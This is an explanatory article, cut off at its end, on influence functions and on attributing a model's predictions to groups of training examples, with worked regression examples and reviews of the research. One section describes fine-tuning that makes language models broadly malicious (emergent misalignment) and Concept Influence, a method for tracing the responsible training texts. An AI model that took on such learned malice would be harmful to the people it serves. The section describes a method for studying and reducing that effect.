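# Explaining model predictions by groups of training examples

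## What it means to explain a prediction by examples

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training examples. Training data attribution, also known as influence analysis, is the study of which of these examples influenced a given prediction. A more familiar approach is to explain a prediction by features of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a patient's record. Most attribution methods score training examples one at a time. A smaller body of work covers groups, both sets of training examples that would change an output if removed together and sets of predictions that are right or wrong because of the same training data.

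### Two answers to one question

For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, was 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. In the training hospitals, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans and 1.2% of the NIH's were labeled as pneumonia, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

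Suppose such a network gives a healthy patient a high pneumonia score, and a doctor wants to know why. A feature explanation marks the part of the image that raised the score. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and their heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why a token in the corner should count as evidence of pneumonia. Painting over the token wouldn't help much, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

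An example explanation instead identifies the training scans behind the prediction, here thousands from Mount Sinai, a third of them labelled as pneumonia, and a large number from the NIH with almost none. The one patient's X-ray can't reveal this pattern. The explanation also suggests an experiment, changing the data and retraining. Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap in the unbalanced cohort is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

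The researchers in this study didn't run an attribution method. They knew which hospital each scan came from and could guess the group. The problem isn't limited to pneumonia. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half their predictive performance on scans from other hospital systems.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) compared explanation by features with explanation by training examples, using a fault they had planted in the training data. They used logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight, to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the roughly 20,000 training patients were children under ten. Koh and Liang deleted 20 children who had not returned, which left four, three of whom had. The resulting model misclassified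 many children in the test set. The weight on the "child" feature did not reveal the fault, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. They found the fault by estimating each training patient's effect on the prediction for one misclassified child. The four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. A further calculation showed that the "child" feature accounted for much of their effect, so explanations by features and by examples can work together.

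### Training in a few terms

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two, a slope and an intercept, while the X-ray network had almost seven million. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example, and training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the training data is small.

The gradient of an example's loss lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes. Each training example in effect pulls the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, and training ideally ends where all the pulls cancel. Removing one example means the remaining pulls no longer cancel, so the parameters settle somewhere else.

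How far the parameters move when an example is removed depends on curvature, which is how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The Hessian is a table that records this curvature for every pair of parameters. If the loss rises steeply, the remaining examples keep the parameters close to their trained values, but if it is nearly flat, removing even an example with a small gradient can move them far. Influence, in the technical sense, combines gradients and curvature to estimate, without retraining, what removing an example would do.

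### The effect of removing a group

Before measuring an effect one has to decide what it is an effect on. The target function, written f, turns the trained parameters into the single number that needs explaining. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, leave the choice to the user: it can be the loss on one test example, an average over many, or the probability of a particular answer. Write D for the training set, S for a group of examples within it, and θ(D) for the parameters that training on D produces. The group effect of S is then

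f(θ(D without S)) − f(θ(D)),

the target after training without the group, minus the target after training on everything. If f is the loss on a test point, a positive effect means that the error grows once the group has gone, so the group was helping. If f is the pneumonia score of the healthy patient and S is the set of positive scans from Mount Sinai, a negative effect means that those scans had pushed the score up.

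When S contains a single example, this is the leave-one-out effect. Computing it for each of n training examples takes n + 1 rounds of training, assuming that training twice on the same data gives the same model (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*). Usually it does not, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. The effect then has to be averaged over repeated runs, and halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many runs. Computing the effect of every group requires far more training, because even twenty examples form more than a million groups.

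Single examples are often not enough to explain a prediction, and the simplest reason is duplication. Suppose two nearly identical scans are the only ones of their kind in the training set. Removing either one barely affects the prediction, because the model can still learn the same thing from the other, but removing both changes it. A ranking of examples by their individual importance would therefore put both scans near the bottom, even though they are decisive together.

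*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) describes a model in which this holds exactly. Data come in types, and the trained model handles a type correctly as long as the training set contains at least one example of it. If one type makes up 10% of test cases and has two training examples, each example has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both raises the error by 10 percentage points. A small neural network behaves the same way on a toy dataset in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026). Deleting any one point from a cluster of two or more doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so only a point alone in its cluster gets a nonzero score.

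Real data are less extreme, since a near-duplicate usually makes up for only part of the effect of removing a point. Still, Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude from earlier experiments that when the members of a group are related, the group's effect is generally larger than the sum of the members' separate effects. The X-ray case is similar. Mount Sinai contributed 14,515 scans labelled as pneumonia, and it is hard to believe that deleting any one of them would have made the network less sensitive to the hospital.

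So far "group" has meant training points that act together, but it can also mean test points whose predictions share a cause. In the readmission example, the four children in the training data are a training group, and the many children whom the model misclassified are a test group. Koh and Liang found the four by tracing one randomly chosen error, so they didn't need to know about the other errors. Showing that those errors have the same source would require tracing them too and comparing the results. Engineers who examine a model's errors in batches call each batch a slice, and usually define it by features, such as all patients under ten. Grouping test points by shared training causes instead can bring together cases that have no obvious feature in common.

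### Influence is not similarity

An older method, which takes less computation, is to show the training examples that most resemble the case being explained. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) describes the message to the user as "similar images I saw in the past were also cat". Resemblance can mean closeness of the raw inputs, of the network's internal representations, or of gradients. Two examples are alike in their gradients if training on them would move the parameters in the same direction.

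Influence concerns what changed the model, and the most influential examples can be very different from the most similar ones. One of Hanawa and colleagues' tests checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicted. Ranking by the angle between gradients passed 99.6% of the time on average, while ranking by influence passed 37% of the time. The researchers advise against using influence scores for similarity explanations, and they are right, since a picture of a dog will not convince a user who asks why the model predicted a cat. But the low score does not show that influence is wrong about causes, because an example from another class can help by marking where a class ends. When Koh and Liang traced a correctly classified photograph of a fish, some of the training images that helped most were of dogs.

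Some similarity measures don't depend on the model, so their rankings can't explain it. Hanawa and colleagues also compared the rankings for a trained network with those for a network with random parameters. Distance between raw inputs gives the same ranking for both, because the calculation doesn't use the network.

The difference is sharper in language models. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the texts behind factual answers from a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, was better at finding passages that state the fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that affect the answer. They measured a passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording the change in the answer's probability,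 which tests adding the passage rather than removing it. The two sets of passages overlapped more as models grew.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared influence estimates with the effect of removing text. For many facts linking two names, such as Paris and France, they cut the sentences that mention both from a Wikipedia corpus and trained a second model on the rest. They then looked at the 261 facts that only the model trained on the full corpus had learned. For these facts, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names, while 66% contained just one. The estimates may miss the true source, or a model may come to predict "Paris" partly because it was trained on a lot of text about Paris. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because the researchers also cut sentences with only one of the names when that name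 was fairly rare. Some of the 66% may therefore be among the sentences whose removal kept the second model from learning the fact. The models were also small, and each was trained only once. Under either explanation, the examples rated most influential often don't look like evidence for the answer.

### What "black box" means, and who can do this

In this literature, a black box is a model whose workings nobody can interpret, even with access to every parameter, because there are too many parameters and none has an obvious meaning. Elsewhere in computing, the term means a system that outsiders can only query. Most influence methods need the model's parameters to compute gradients, and they need the training data because they attribute predictions to training examples. An outsider who can only send questions to a commercial chatbot has neither, and so cannot use these methods.

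Other approaches need less. Retraining works with any kind of model and uses only the retrained models' outputs, but it requires the data, the training recipe and a lot of compute. Measuring similarity between raw inputs requires only the data, while measuring it between internal representations again requires access to the model's internals.

Someone who has the training data but not the model can train a stand-in and attribute its predictions instead. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested this on ResNet-9, a small image classifier. They retrained the real model on random subsets of the data and scored the attributions by how well they predicted the ranking of the retrained models' outputs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. A stand-in with exactly the same design scored 0.32, which was the best case for this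 model but still modest. A stand-in from the same design family with a quarter of the parameters scored 0.28, and ResNet-18, a deeper relative, scored only 0.10. Training the stand-ins to copy the real model's outputs made little difference. Knowing the design family therefore matters more than knowing the size, and being able to query the model is a poor substitute for knowing either.

### Origins

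The ideas come from statistics. Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treated an estimator, any rule that turns data into a number, as a function with a derivative. This derivative measures how fast the estimate changes as a single value gains a little weight in the data. The aim was to find estimators that a few bad values could not ruin. In ordinary least-squares regression, by contrast, one sufficiently extreme point can move the fitted line anywhere.

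People who fitted regressions had a more practical worry, that a few data points could have too much effect on the fit. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each point contributes to the fitted coefficients. It combines how badly the line misses the point with how unusual the point's position is. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, assembled tools for finding points with high influence or high leverage. Leverage is the pull a point has on the line because of its position. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationship. These problems were small by later standards, and one of the datasets had 24 cases.

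Koh and Liang brought the method to machine learning in 2017. The main obstacle was the Hessian, which is too large to write down for a network with millions of parameters, so they used calculations that don't require constructing it. Later researchers extended the approach to language models with billions of parameters. But the estimate assumes that the model changes only slightly, which is reasonable for one patient in 20,000 and doubtful for all the patients of one hospital. Koh and Liang ended their paper with that case as an open question: "how does a subpopulation of patients from this hospital affect the model?"

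## Choosing what to measure and which points to group

Koh and Liang's question about the patients of one hospital has no single answer. Training on those patients' data might raise one person's predicted risk, lower the average error and make the model worse at a second hospital. Before calculating anything, an analyst has to choose which number to explain, whether to ask about removing data or adding it, and which points to group together.

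### One output, one loss or an average

The narrowest quantity to measure is the model's output on one test point. It suits a doctor who asks why a pneumonia score is high, and it can be measured without knowing whether the patient has pneumonia. The loss on that test point requires the correct label, but it separates training data that improved the prediction from training data that made it worse.

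Influence may also estimate one of these targets better than the other, as a small regression shows. Its five training points are A and B at (1, 0), C at (2, 0), and D and E at (3, 4). The model is a line through the origin, so its slope is the only parameter. Least squares sets the slope to the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 24/24 = 1. Removing D and E changes the slope to 0, so the output at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0, a group effect of −1. If the true value there is 2, the squared error rises from 1 to 4, a group effect of +3.

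Influence divides the group's pull on the slope by the curvature. D and E each lie 1 above the line at x = 3, so each has a pull of 3, and the curvature is the sum of x², or 24. The estimated change in the output is −6/24 = −0.25, a quarter of the true effect. The estimated change in the loss is +0.5, only a sixth of the true effect, because the squared error curves upwards as the slope falls, while the influence estimate follows a straight line. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found the same problem on real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. Where there is a choice, they recommend a target with little curvature, such as a linear model's raw score instead of its loss.

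For questions about the whole model, the usual target is the average loss over many test points. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) allow any function of the parameters, which they call a property function. They point out that some properties, including fairness, are not sums over test points, so adding up explanations of single predictions will not explain them. Gradient methods, however, need a smooth target. Accuracy counts right answers and doesn't change when the parameters move very slightly, so in practice researchers use the average loss instead.

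Averaging a group's effect over test cases can hide opposite effects. In one of Koh and colleagues' datasets, some groups of training examples had only positive labels, and these groups improved the model on positive test cases but made it worse on negative ones.

With language models, the target is usually the loss on a piece of text, which depends on the property of interest and on everything else in the text. Sindlinger and colleagues try to isolate the property by subtraction. To study reflexive pronouns, they take a training sentence's influence on "The boy hurt himself" and subtract its influence on "The boy hurt herself". The two sentences differ only in the pronoun, so any influence that has to do with boys or hurting should largely cancel.

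The choice of loss also matters for the training documents, because influence uses their gradients too. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so that it could have learned each fact only from known documents. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, produces almost no gradient for a word that the model already predicts confidently, even if that word states the fact. An alternative loss uses log-odds, which compare the probability of the right word with the combined probability of all the others. When the right word has a probability of 0.99, the log-odds gradient is a hundred times as large as the cross-entropy gradient.

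In one test, with 50 documents for each fact and as many decoys as real documents, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents. Using log-odds raised this to 35%, and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) in each document raised it further, to 100%. Results also improved by a factor of up to 4.9 on a separate benchmark that involves retraining, so the gain isn't confined to invented facts.

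### Behaviours that no single test point captures

Suppose a chatbot turns malicious after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Each malicious answer also has a topic and a vocabulary, and ordinary influence tends to find training texts that share those. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a target that represents the behaviour itself.

The method starts inside the network. At each layer the model represents a text as a long list of numbers, its activations, and interpretability researchers have found directions in this space that correspond to recognisable concepts. Such a direction, v, may come from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations. It may also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. The dot product of v with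 the activations measures how strongly the concept is present, and Kowal and colleagues make this number the target. Its gradient replaces the gradient of the test loss in the influence formula:

influence on the concept = (gradient of the concept's activation on a test text) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training example's loss),

where H is the Hessian. The rest of the calculation stays the same. Test texts don't disappear entirely, since the activations have to come from some text. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own answers, choosing those that showed the trait most strongly and averaging the gradients over as many as five. But the target no longer depends on the probability of the exact words in those answers.

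The researchers tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each with half sound examples and half bad ones. Depending on the dataset, the bad examples were extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Training on such narrow material can make a model malicious on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Another language model then scored the retrained model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

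On all four datasets, removing Concept Influence's top-ranked examples lowered Qwen's evil score more than removing ordinary influence's top-ranked examples. Training only on the top-ranked examples raised the score. The full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score near 1, while a selected subset produced scores about ten times as high. Because these tests involve retraining, they are good evidence that the rankings identify data that matter, but they don't show that the size of any individual influence score is right.

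Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts by dropping the Hessian and using a simpler account of how the parameters affect the activations. Projection difference measures how much further a training answer lies along v than the model's own answer would. The vector filter measures only how far the training answer lies along v. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and projection difference took 142, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence. The last two figures exclude the work of preparing the inverse Hessian. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, perhaps because a wrong sum doesn't look malicious.

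On real data, however, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning a base model on the human-written OpenAssistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. These differences in evil are small on a 100-point scale, so the result is better evidence that 5% of the data is enough to teach instruction following than that the filter makes the model safer. All these methods need a direction for the concept, so someone must already suspect the behaviour or have another way of finding the direction.

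### Removing data or adding it

Determining whether a hospital's data caused a prediction requires estimating the effect of removing that data, while deciding whether to buy another hospital's data requires estimating the effect of adding it. The influence estimate for adding a group is the estimate for removing it with the sign reversed, but the true effects differ in more than sign.

Removing D from the five-point regression lowers the slope from 1 to 12/15 = 0.8. Adding another copy of D instead raises it from 1 to 36/33, or about 1.09. The influence estimate is a change of 0.125 in both cases, which is too small for the removal and too large for the addition, because it uses the original curvature of 24 both times. D contributes 9 of the 24, so the curvature is 15 after the removal and 33 after the addition.

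In linear regression the correction is exact. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives the effect of removing a point as its influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage. By the same algebra, the divisor for adding a copy is 1 + h. The leverage of D is 9/24 = 0.375. E has the same x as D, so their leverages add up to 0.75. Removing both therefore changes the slope by −1, four times the estimate of −0.25. Adding a copy of each changes it by 0.14.

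Koh and colleagues report that, beyond least squares too, influence usually underestimates the effect of removing a group and overestimates the effect of adding one. If the target is a loss, its curvature can contribute to these errors. Heo and colleagues extend the influence formula with a second-order term that has the same sign whether the group is removed or added. Where the loss curves upwards, this term makes the damage from removing helpful data larger than the influence estimate, and the benefit from adding such data smaller. It also makes the benefit from removing harmful data smaller than the estimate, so in that case influence overestimates the effect of removal.

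Adding up individual scores can mislead anyone who buys or selects data. Two near-duplicate examples can both have high scores even though the second adds little to the first, so a buyer who adds up the scores pays for the same information twice. In Heo and colleagues' tests on small models, earlier influence-based methods selected mostly from a few classes and did worse than random selection.

### Where the groups come from

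Some groups exist before the analysis, such as a hospital's patients, a supplier's files, an annotator's labels, or the members of a demographic group. These groups have an obvious meaning, and somebody can act on the result, for instance by dropping the supplier. But a recorded category may not match what the model learned. For example, a hospital may have several scanners, only one of which causes problems.

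Clustering can find groups that nobody recorded. Ley and colleagues compared clusters of raw features, of the network's internal representations, and of gradients taken with respect to activations near the output rather than parameters. Gradient clusters worked best in their tests, which makes sense because examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways. But these clusters can be hard to describe because their members may not look alike.

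Sparse autoencoders provide labelled groups. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training texts that activate each feature, so a text can belong to several groups. They tested this on a malicious answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while Concept Influence favored groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups also reduced the evil score more when Concept Influence ranked them. But the autoencoder came from Gemma, while the model under study was Qwen, so the groups reflect Gemma's representations of the texts.

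A third option is to search for the group with the largest effect on the target. The group's effect needs an independent check, because the search tends to pick groups whose effect is overestimated.

How a group was formed also affects how well influence can predict the effect of removing it. Removing a random tenth of a large training set leaves nearly the same mix of examples. The gradients of the removed points largely cancel, and the curvature of the total loss falls by about a tenth in every direction, so the parameters change very little.

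In a coherent group the pulls add up, and the group may supply most of the curvature in one direction. In the regression, D and E supply 18 of the 24 units of curvature, so removing them leaves little to hold the slope in place. Koh and colleagues show that the error in the influence estimate can be especially large when few of the remaining points lie in the same direction as the removed ones. They therefore tested groups chosen to make the estimate fail, made up of points with similar features or gradients, points from a single class, or points with high influence on the same test case. Good accuracy on random groups is weak evidence that the estimate will be accurate for a coherent group, such as the points from one hospital.

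### Group size and the cost of scoring

Very small groups may have no measurable effect. Ley and colleagues argue that one example among billions is unlikely to change a model by a statistically significant amount, and some training methods are designed to prevent this, for example to protect privacy. Very large groups have visible effects but fit the assumption of a small change less well. Koh and colleagues studied groups ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. A sensible choice is the smallest group whose effect can be distinguished from the differences between repeated training runs.

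Grouping can also save computation. Methods usually score a group by computing a gradient for every member and adding up the resulting influences. Ley and colleagues' method, Generalized Group Data Attribution, adds up the members' losses first and computes one gradient for the total. This takes about as long as computing the gradient of a single example, if the group fits into one batch. Because gradients add, the score still equals the sum of the members' influences, and the only information lost is how much each member contributed. Variants that also estimate the curvature from these batched gradients do change the scores.

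With groups of 1,024 examples, the time for one gradient method fell from 311 to 6.6 seconds on handwritten digits (MNIST), from 492 to 35 seconds on small photographs (CIFAR-10), and from 1,043 to 100 seconds on pairs of questions and texts (QNLI). To check fidelity, Ley and colleagues removed the data rated most important, retrained the model, and measured the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, removing groups of up to 64 examples caused roughly the same drop as removing individually chosen examples.

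Finding mislabelled examples was harder. On QNLI, one version of influence scored 0.667 with single examples, 0.695 with groups of 4 and 0.508 with groups of 256, where guessing at random would score about 0.5.

Group scores even did better than individual scores at choosing data to discard. After deleting the half of CIFAR-10 rated least important, accuracy was 90.7% with groups of 1,024 and 84.4% with single examples. This is odd evidence for group scores, because they contain less information than individual ones. Large groups may simply have spread the deletions more evenly over the dataset, and the pruning tables don't include random deletion for comparison.

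### Groups that mix helpful and harmful points

In the five-point regression, the influence estimates are that removing C raises the slope by 0.17 and removing D lowers it by 0.125. These effects mostly cancel, so a group of C and D scores only about +0.04 and looks unimportant, although each point alone has a score of larger magnitude. Ley and colleagues found this kind of mixture on MNIST, where the most important random groups of 64 points were about half helpful and half harmful. The most important gradient cluster of that size, however, contained only helpful points.

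Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, examined the differences within a group that such totals hide. They took 100 random groups, each a tenth of MNIST, and split each group into two clusters according to its members' estimated effects on the parameters. They then compared how the two clusters affected the loss on each of the ten digits. The cosine similarity, which would be 1 if the patterns matched, had a median of −0.03 and exceeded 0.36 in only a tenth of the groups. In one group, the clusters had opposite effects on several digits. The two clusters' scores still add up to the group's original score, so splitting a group shows these differences without changing the estimate.

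Choi and colleagues found that, in three models, random groups whose members' scores varied more tended to have larger estimation errors. They measured these errors against a reweighted version of the trained model rather than full retraining.

Mixed clusters cause a related problem when clustering is used only to save computation. In *Clustered Influence Functions*, Badó and Fenech (2026) use clustering to score many different groups for the same model. Applying the inverse curvature to a group's summed gradient takes the most computation, and it ordinarily has to be done separately for each group. Their method first clusters the training examples by gradient, applies the inverse curvature once to each cluster's average gradient, and stores the results. To score any group, it counts how many of the group's members fall into each cluster, multiplies each cluster's stored result by that count,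 and adds the products. They list cross-validation and detecting poisoned examples as uses.

For 150 groups from CIFAR-10, the time fell from 32.1 to 2.1 hours on LeNet, a small image network, and from 75 to 5.4 hours on the larger ResNet-18. The reported rank correlations were 0.94 for LeNet and 0.75 for ResNet-18, but the ResNet-18 figure rose to 0.94 with 50 clusters. More clusters help because the method replaces each point with the average of its cluster, so it treats helpful and harmful points in a loose cluster alike. Even with perfect clusters, the method can only reproduce the ordinary influence estimate, including its errors on large coherent groups.

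The table pairs some common questions with targets and groups that suit them.

| Question | Suitable target | Suitable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this patient get a high score? | The output for that patient | Patients from one source, or clusters with similar gradients |
| Which data caused this error? | The loss on that case | Clusters whose members all raise the loss |
| Should we keep this supplier's data? | Average loss, separately for each kind of test case | Everything from that supplier |
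| Which data make the model unfair? | A smooth measure of the unfairness | Demographic groups or data sources |
| Which texts made the chatbot malicious? | The activation of a concept direction | Texts that share an interpretable feature |
| Which data should we buy? | Average loss after adding the data | Candidate batches without near-duplicates |

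## Estimating a group's effect by adding up its members

An analyst can measure a group's effect on a chosen target by retraining the model without the group. Retraining takes too long when there are many groups to compare, so most methods instead estimate the effect of removing each member on its own and add up the estimates. These sums often rank groups in roughly the right order, but they can be far from the actual size of an effect. A model with one parameter can show why.

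The example from here on is a new set of five points, again lettered A to E. A and B are both at (2, 3), C is at (1, 4), and D and E are both at (1, −2.5). The model is again a line through the origin. The sum of xy and the sum of x² are both 11, so the least-squares slope is 1. The target is the prediction at x = 1, which equals the slope.

### From a small change in weight to full removal

Removing a point all at once is hard to analyse, but changing its weight slightly is easy. Koh and Liang start from the average training loss, R(θ), and put a small extra weight ε on the loss of one point z. The new parameters minimise

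R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Each of the n training points has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z completely.

The next step is to find how far the parameters move. At the trained parameters the gradient of R is zero. After the reweighting, the gradient of the new total has to be zero instead. For a small movement Δ, this condition is approximately

H Δ + ε ∇L(z) + ε ∇²L(z) Δ = 0,

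where H is the Hessian of R, ∇L(z) is the gradient of z's loss, and ∇²L(z) is the curvature of z's loss. The last term multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so the derivation drops it. What remains gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, turns a pull on the parameters into a movement. The movement is larger where the average loss is flatter.

The target changes by the dot product of its own gradient, ∇f, with Δ. All of this holds for a tiny ε. The final step assumes that it still holds when ε goes all the way to −1/n, which gives the influence estimate for removing z:

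influence of z = (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The loss here is half the squared error, which avoids stray factors of 2. Point A lies 1 above the line at x = 2, so its gradient is −2. The average curvature is 11/5, and the target's gradient is 1. The estimated change from removing A is therefore (1/5) × (5/11) × (−2) = −2/11, a fall of about 0.18. Actually removing A leaves a sum of xy of 5 and a sum of x² of 7, so the slope falls to 5/7, a drop of 2/7 or about 0.29.

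The gap comes entirely from the dropped term. A supplies 4 of the 11 units of curvature, so removing it leaves 7, but the estimate still divides by 11. The term usually matters little in a large dataset, because each point supplies only a tiny share of the curvature. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, then took the 500 most influential images for one test case and retrained the model with each image removed, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

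### Why the estimate for a group is a sum

To remove a group S, the same derivation puts the weight ε on every member. The sum of the members' gradients replaces the single gradient, and nothing else changes:

influence of S = (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ (sum of ∇L(z) over the members of S).

Every member's gradient is multiplied by the same H⁻¹ and the same ∇f, so the result, called the additive estimate, is the sum of the members' separate influences. Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of the true effect. The derivation uses two linear approximations, one for how the parameters respond to the weights and one for how the target responds to the parameters. Either can fail for a group. In the five-point example, the target is the slope itself, so only the first can fail.

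Koh and colleagues describe the extrapolation as a path. Let t be the fraction of the group's weight that has been removed. Influence extends the rate of change at t = 0 in a straight line to t = 1. For A and B together, the true fall in the slope is 4t/(11 − 8t), while the estimate is 4t/11. The two are close at t = 0.1 (0.039 and 0.036), but the gap grows at t = 0.5 (0.29 and 0.18) and t = 1 (1.33 and 0.36). The true fall speeds up because removing weight from A and B reduces the curvature, so each further removal changes the slope more.

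The sum is popular because it is convenient. Once an analyst has the n scores for a target, they need only add scores to estimate any group's effect and sort them to find the M points with the highest total. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that many practical methods still use this approach, which ignores interactions between training points.

### The inverse Hessian in large networks

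In the five-point regression, inverting the Hessian means dividing by a number, but the X-ray network has almost seven million parameters, so its Hessian would have nearly 49 trillion entries. The derivation also assumes that the model has been trained to the lowest point of a loss that curves upwards in every direction. As Sindlinger and colleagues point out, a neural network's loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, and training rarely reaches the lowest point. If any direction is completely flat, H⁻¹ doesn't exist.

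The standard fix replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix and adds a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and ignores the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. With the usual losses, it has no negative curvature. Damping prevents nearly flat directions from producing enormous estimates. The fix also changes what influence approximates. According to Choi and colleagues, the new estimate approximates the proximal Bregman response, the model reached by reweighting the group while penalising movement away from the trained model.

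The size of the matrix is still a problem, but the calculation requires only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector. Koh and Liang multiply H⁻¹ by the target's gradient once, then take the dot product of the result with every training gradient. They give two ways to compute the product in small steps. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving large systems of equations, uses the whole training set at every step. The other method, LiSSA, is based on the same idea as the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, with a matrix in place of a, and uses a random training example at each step. For the digit classifier, 10 runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results.

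Neither conjugate gradients nor LiSSA is easy to use on a large network. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tests conjugate gradients on the unrepaired Hessian of a model for images and text. The largest influence score was 0.19 after 10 steps, 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160, so the answer depended on when the calculation stopped. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that LiSSA can need thousands of steps. Stopping it early mainly distorts the directions with low curvature, and their experiments show that good influence estimates depend on those directions.

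The alternative is to assume that the matrix has a simple structure. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and builds its curvature matrix from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. The drawback is that K-FAC assumes inputs and gradients vary independently. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from the gradients themselves. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) lists EK-FAC estimates for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

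More accurate curvature seems to give better influence scores. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found this consistently when they compared the approximations on small networks that classify digits. Most of the loss in quality came from the curvature values that EK-FAC corrects. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the same correction in language models, though they worked with compressed gradients.

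Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to reduce the number of steps from thousands to hundreds. They tested how well summed influences predicted the ranking of outputs from models retrained on random subsets of the data. On a convolutional image network, the rank correlation was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA averaged over several trained models, though some of that gain may come from the averaging.

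Methods that use less compute simplify further. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) ranks TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, below EK-FAC and ASTRA in fidelity. Gradient similarity ranks last because it ignores curvature and just multiplies the two gradients.

Storage is also a problem, because a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one training example's gradient takes 16 GB. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) reduce each gradient to a limited number of well-chosen coordinates and store little more than their signs. On models with up to 32 billion parameters, their method used less than 16 KB per example and remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much.

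All these methods still estimate the group's effect by adding up its members' scores. Each method uses the same matrix in place of H⁻¹ for every member, so a better matrix can improve the scores but can't account for interactions between members.

### Three pairs in the wrong order

The five-point regression needs none of these approximations, because its curvature is exactly 11. The sum fails anyway.

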